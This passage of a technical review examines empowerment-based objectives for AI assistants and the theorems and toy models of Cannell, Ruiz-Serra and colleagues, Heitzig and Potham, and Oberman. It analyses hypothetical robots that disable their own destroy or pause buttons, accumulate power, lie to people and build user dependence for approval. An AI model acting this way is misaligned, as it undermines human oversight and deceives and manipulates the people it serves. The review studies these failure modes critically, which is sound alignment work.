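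Cannell gave three answers. First, the "almost" in his title leaves room for the AI to learn people's short-term values directly and use empowerment only for the long term. Second, an AI far more capable than people would gain little by rewriting them, since it could create wealth for them more efficiently itself. Third, it would have to preserve a person's identity for "their" empowerment to mean anything. Steiner replied that preserving identity would only constrain the search, and the AI would still look for the most power-hungry version of the person that still counted as the same person.

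The first answer is the best of the three, but it gives up much of the original claim, because the AI now needs a model of what people value. Cannell also conceded that the AI may have an incentive to make people as patient as it is. In the savings example, making a person that patient would be enough to stop them from ever spending.

Other objections concerned people who deliberately give up options, such as a tourist in a submarine or a protester tied to a tree. The same commenter cited Du and colleagues' copilot, which hovered instead of landing when the weight on empowerment was too high. Cannell answered that the game is too short to show convergence, and that landing would be the most empowering plan if fuel were limited and the pilot could live on for years afterward. This is a fair reply about the lander, but someone then has to choose the time horizon. The commenter pointed out that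 the AI hovers if the horizon is short and never lets you spend your money if it is long.

The hardest case came from the commenter JenniferRM, who imagined deciding to die after 500 years of proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn. Cannell agreed that an AI maximizing only that person's empowerment would always oppose that choice, though by then the person might be too powerful for its opposition to matter. JenniferRM replied that having to overpower or negotiate with the AI would already be a failure. Cannell later argued that a fully aligned AI should prevent suicide anyway. His example was a man who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray gives him a brain tumor, and who would have wanted someone to intervene if asked before the tumor.

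That example is persuasive about the tumor, but not about a considered decision made over centuries. It also doesn't answer JenniferRM's broader point that such an AI would resist any reduction in a person's empowerment, however small.

### A box that scrambles every choice

Another commenter criticized the definition with a thought experiment in which a person stands in front of a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. The person's empowerment is enormous because every action leads to a different future, but they have no way to bring about a future they would like.

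Cannell had already noticed a related flaw. Some fairly short string of characters, typed into the internet now, would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Your empowerment, measured as plain channel capacity, therefore includes control of that money, although you could never work out the string. He suggested counting only what an agent could feasibly do. This would fix the cryptocurrency case but not the box case, because every action in front of the box is easy to perform. The person doesn't know which action leads to which future, and channel capacity doesn't depend on that knowledge.

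### From attaining goals to empowerment

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues turned these worries into theorems. In their set-up, a person has one of N possible goals and keeps it for T steps. A robot shares the environment but doesn't know the goal. The theorems connect three quantities:

- Goal-attainment capability is the (discounted) probability that the person would reach a given goal if they pursued it.
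- Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the sequence of states that follows. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens.
- Empowerment is again a channel capacity, here from the person's actions to the whole sequence of states.

The main theorem puts them in order:

minimum implied by capability ≤ goal revelation ≤ effective empowerment ≤ empowerment

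The first step considers an observer who guesses the person's goal from the outcome. Suppose there are four equally likely, mutually exclusive goals, and the person reaches whichever one they pursue 90% of the time. The observer can then guess correctly at least 90% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing, limits the observer's remaining uncertainty to 0.63 bits. The observer started with 2 bits of uncertainty, so the outcome must have revealed at least 1.37 bits about the goal.

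The second step holds because the goal can affect events only through the person's actions. The third follows from the definitions.

If the person always acts the same way for a given goal and situation, goal revelation equals effective empowerment. With four goals, neither can exceed 2 bits, however large the person's empowerment is. If that empowerment is 20 bits, the person uses at most 2 of them, but an assistant that maximizes empowerment is rewarded for all 20.

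### Seven useless switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show with two counterexamples that the chain runs in only one direction. In the first, a person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. There is also a board with seven switches unrelated to any of the goals. The robot can either make the switches work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the switches.

With the switches working, at each of the three steps the person can flip one of the seven or wait, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences of states. With the rooms open, the person can enter any of the four at the first, second or third step, or never enter one, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 sequences.

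| What the robot makes available | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Chance of reaching the chosen goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven switches | log₂ 512 = 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Four rooms | log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 | 2 | 100% |

A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment therefore chooses the switches. It would do so even with two switches instead of seven, since two already give 27 sequences, or 4.75 bits. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

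The designer could prevent this by leaving the switches out of the sensor, but would have to know that nobody cares about them, which is knowledge about goals. The problem does not arise in the theorem linking empowerment to average reward, because the theorem assumes that a pattern of switches is as likely to be the goal as a room is.

The example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show that it is common. The robot has to choose between the board and the rooms. An assistant that could offer both would have no reason to block the rooms. But real assistants often have to choose, for instance when screen space or a user's time is limited.

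### An interface that delivers the wrong thing

The second counterexample concerns goal revelation. Suppose a drinks machine has a button for tea and one for coffee. It works 90% of the time and otherwise produces nothing. Someone who sees the result learns nine times out of ten which drink the customer wanted, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the wires are swapped, the tea button produces coffee and the coffee button produces tea, each still 90% of the time. An observer who knows about the swap learns as much as before, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But customers who press the button for the drink they want now never get it.

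Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for any number of goals and any rearrangement that moves every goal. Empowerment doesn't change either, because the buttons still lead to the same set of results. The swap does lower the minimum implied by capability, from 0.53 bits to zero.

The proof assumes that people keep pressing the same buttons. Real customers would soon learn to press the other button, which would restore their capability. The result matters more when people can't work out the rearrangement, with the encrypting box as the extreme case.

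### Random environments and interaction logs

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in 1,000 random environments that were not designed to make the measures differ. Each environment had 50 states, and in every state the person chose among eight actions. Each action led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities, and every outcome was also a possible goal.

The three measures followed the predicted order in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits, and the minimum implied by capability 0.274 bits. The best state was the same under empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and under goal revelation and the capability minimum in 41.8%.

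The researchers compare this agreement to a coin flip, which understates it, since two random picks among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time. When the measures disagreed, the difference was usually small. On average, the state with the highest capability minimum ranked above 96% of the others in goal revelation.

They also warn that the simulation favors agreement. It covers only one step and contains no swapped wires. It also has no useless switches, because every outcome is a possible goal. Agreement fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew, so it may be lower in richer settings.

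A second theorem lets developers estimate a minimum for goal revelation from usage records. The estimate requires only the share of interactions in which people got what they wanted and the average number of goals satisfied per interaction, intended or not. With four goals, a success rate of 90% and one goal satisfied each time, the minimum is again 1.37 bits. If a system always satisfied one goal but never the one the person wanted, the minimum would still be 0.42 bits, so developers must also check the success rate. The researchers recommend using the estimate for monitoring and not as a reward, because a system trained on its own measurement would corrupt it.

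### Measuring power by the goals a person can reach

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, August 2026) instead measures goal attainment directly. Its measure starts with a capability C for each goal. C is 1 if the goal holds now and 0 if the interaction ends before the goal is reached. Otherwise, C is the expected capability at the next step multiplied by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a goal that someone is certain to reach in three steps has C = 0.73.

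Individual power adds up these capabilities over every goal the person might have:

I = log₂ Σ C^z

The exponent z, which must exceed 1, gives more weight to reliable options. With z = 2, two goals that someone can always reach are worth log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, while two goals that they can reach only half the time are worth log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit.

The robot uses a model of how people would behave if they had each goal, including their mistakes and false beliefs, but it doesn't try to find out which goal a person has. This makes the measure sensitive to failures that empowerment doesn't detect. A person in front of the encrypting box has almost no chance of reaching any particular goal, and customers of the miswired drinks machine have no chance.

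However, the measure depends heavily on the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a designer could avoid choosing a list by treating every possible state of the world as a goal, but the robot would then choose the useless switches again. In three steps a person can reach 64 patterns on the board of seven switches, including the starting one, which is worth 6 bits if discounting is negligible. With the rooms open they can reach only five states, the four rooms and their starting place, which is worth 2.32 bits.

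### Protecting the person with the least power

Heitzig and Potham also combine the power of several people:

P = −log₂ Σ over people of 2^(−w·I)

The larger w is, the more the result depends on whoever has the least power. The table shows two people with w = 1.

| First person (bits) | Second person (bits) | Sum (bits) | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.32 |
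| 3 | 0 | 3 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −0.001 |

If two people start with 1 bit each, an action that gives the first person 2 more bits and takes 1 from the second raises the sum but lowers P. No gain for the first person can make up for the loss of the second person's last bit. More generally, taking one person's last bit lowers P no matter how much up to 2^w − 1 others, who also start with 1 bit each, gain. With w = 3, that limit is seven people.

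This would protect a bystander much better than the sum of two people's empowerment does, but it can be very demanding. With w = 10, the robot would refuse to take one person's last bit of empowerment even to increase that of 1,023 others without limit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

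The full objective also penalizes uneven power over time and uncertainty about the future. Heitzig and Potham have the robot choose better-scoring actions more often but not always, because a robot that strictly maximized the objective would exploit any errors in the measure.

### How many options to offer

An empowerment maximizer would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham show in a toy model that their robot would stop at a limited number. A person chooses among k options, each of which achieves a different goal. The person is imperfectly rational and picks the right option with probability e^b / (e^b + k − 1), where a larger b means fewer mistakes. Individual power is then

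I = log₂ k + z · log₂ [ e^b / (e^b + k − 1) ]

A longer menu raises the first term, because it puts more goals within reach, and lowers the second, because the person makes more mistakes. The best compromise is

k = (e^b − 1) / (z − 1)

With b = 3 and z = 2, this gives about 19 options.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
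| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 83% | 2.32 | 1.80 |
| 19 | 53% | 4.25 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 17% | 6.64 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 9.97 | −1.36 |

The robot avoids a menu of 1,000, but a person with b = 3 still picks the wrong option from its preferred menu almost half the time. With z = 2, anyone with b of 3 or more has only about a one in two chance of picking the right option from the best menu. A designer who wanted fewer errors would need a much larger z. With z = 10, the best menu for a person with b = 3 has two options, and they pick the right one 95% of the time. Heitzig and Potham argue for z = 2 mainly because of its mathematical symmetry, which is a weak reason to accept so many mistakes.

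### Incentives proved in toy models

Heitzig and Potham prove three further results about what their robot would do. Each concerns one person in a very simple situation.

**Asking for confirmation.** The person wants the robot to do A or B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether choosing or confirming. With a discount factor of 0.99, the person's capability is 0.89 if the robot obeys immediately and 0.96 if it asks once for confirmation. Asking once also reduces the chance of the wrong result from 10% to about 1.2%. A second confirmation lowers capability slightly, because it adds delay and people sometimes fail to confirm what they want, so the robot asks only once. This calculation assumes that the robot's objective counts only the person's power at the present moment.

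**Making commitments.** If the robot can bind itself to a course of action, it never does worse by committing to what it would have done anyway. It usually does better, because people can then plan around it. For example, someone who knows that a door will open at five can arrange to be there. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person and a robot that always takes its best action. It also assumes that the robot can communicate its whole plan, which Heitzig and Potham admit will generally be impossible.

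Each working button gives the person another choice, which adds 1 bit to their power. But the person loses the robot's help while it is paused, and loses it permanently if they destroy it. For most settings, the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. It also disables the pause button if people would press it too often or if they depend on the robot too much.

In the paper's numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power when the robot is running and 90 when it isn't. The robot allows pausing if the chance of a pause is below about 1 in 11 per step. That figure is too generous by the paper's own definitions. The objective weights a state with I bits of power by 2^(−I), when the parameters multiply to 1, but the proof uses 1/I. With the correct weight, the robot allows pausing only if

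p < 1 / [γ (2^d − 1)]

where p is the chance of a pause, γ is the robot's discount factor and d is the number of bits its help is worth. At d = 10 and γ = 0.99, p must be below about 1 in 1,000. A robot whose help is worth 1 bit would still always allow a pause. The general conclusion therefore survives, but the robot becomes much harder to pause as people come to depend on it, which is when the ability to pause it may matter most.

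### Incentives they only conjecture

Heitzig and Potham expect several other behaviors, some of them welcome, but don't prove them. The robot would tend to follow social norms, because people plan on the assumption that others will follow them. It would usually divide resources equally. It would hand over something dangerous only if the person seemed unlikely to come to harm, and it would be even less likely to do so if the person might hurt others.

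Others are less welcome. The robot might gain power faster than the people it serves, for instance by doing research whose results only it can understand. It might also give people false beliefs about one another. Suppose two neighbors can repair a dam only if both turn up, but each stays home because they expect the other to do the same. The robot could falsely tell each that the other is already on the way. Both would then go and have more power over what happens to their homes.

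In this example the lie is self-fulfilling, but the objective would also favor lies that stay false, as long as they helped people reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between people's beliefs about others and the robot's predictions. They don't treat these behaviors as clear failures, because the robot would adopt them only when they increased overall human power.

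All these results, proved or conjectured, concern a robot that already has an accurate model of the world and of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham leave tests with learned models and real people to future work.

### When the assistant shapes the person's choices

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models how an AI that only gives advice can still reduce people's options, as they gradually lose the freedom to ignore it. A driver asks an assistant for directions, finds them reliable and stops checking. A year later, the driver follows every turn and couldn't work out the route alone.

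In the model, ε is the share of the person's behavior that follows the advice. It changes from one round to the next:

ε_next = (1 − δ) · ε + η · (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. In each round the adviser can answer as helpfully as possible, which builds no reliance, or send a slightly less useful message that makes the person more dependent. The adviser's reward is the person's approval. People who rely on the adviser question it less and rate it higher, so building reliance raises its reward in every later round.

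Oberman gives an example in which building reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises ε from 0 to 0.01. Reliance doesn't fade, so this adds 0.01 to approval in each later round, and each round counts 95% as much as the one before. Over a session of 15 rounds, the extra approval adds up to 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 lost. Over 16 rounds it adds up to 0.102, so the adviser's best policy is to start building reliance. If the relationship never ends, the adviser keeps building it for 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice about 47% of the time.

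Nothing about the adviser's reward has changed between these cases. A developer who tested it only in short sessions would see helpful answers and could miss what the same reward favors in an assistant with a long memory. Oberman compares three safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the adviser's influence once, at launch | Limits influence at the start | Influence can grow afterwards |
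| Capping its influence permanently | Limits how much of what the person could secure alone the adviser can take away | The adviser may still build reliance up to the cap |
| Erasing its memory after short sessions | Removes the reason to build reliance | Influence can still be high within a session if the person is trusting |

None of them undoes harm from advice the person has already followed. A cap's guarantee is also weak over long periods. With the same discounting, a 1% cap ensures that the person loses at most a fifth of the largest possible value, and a 5% cap gives no guarantee.

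The adviser in this model seeks approval, but the model also shows how two measures of empowerment differ. A driver who follows every instruction could still turn the other way, so their empowerment is unchanged. But their effective empowerment falls, so the assistant of Myers and colleagues, for example, would earn no reward from a user who always follows its instructions.

Goal-attainment capability may not fall at all, because a goal counts as attainable even if the person depends entirely on the robot to reach it. Heitzig and Potham propose to discourage such dependence by having the robot assume that, at every step, it has a small chance of breaking down or turning against people.

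Oberman leaves out changes in what people want, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues hold a person's goal fixed during each interaction, so neither model can be used to test Steiner's worry that an AI might make people love power for its own sake. A person changed in that way might follow no advice, reach every goal they had left, and score well on all these measures.
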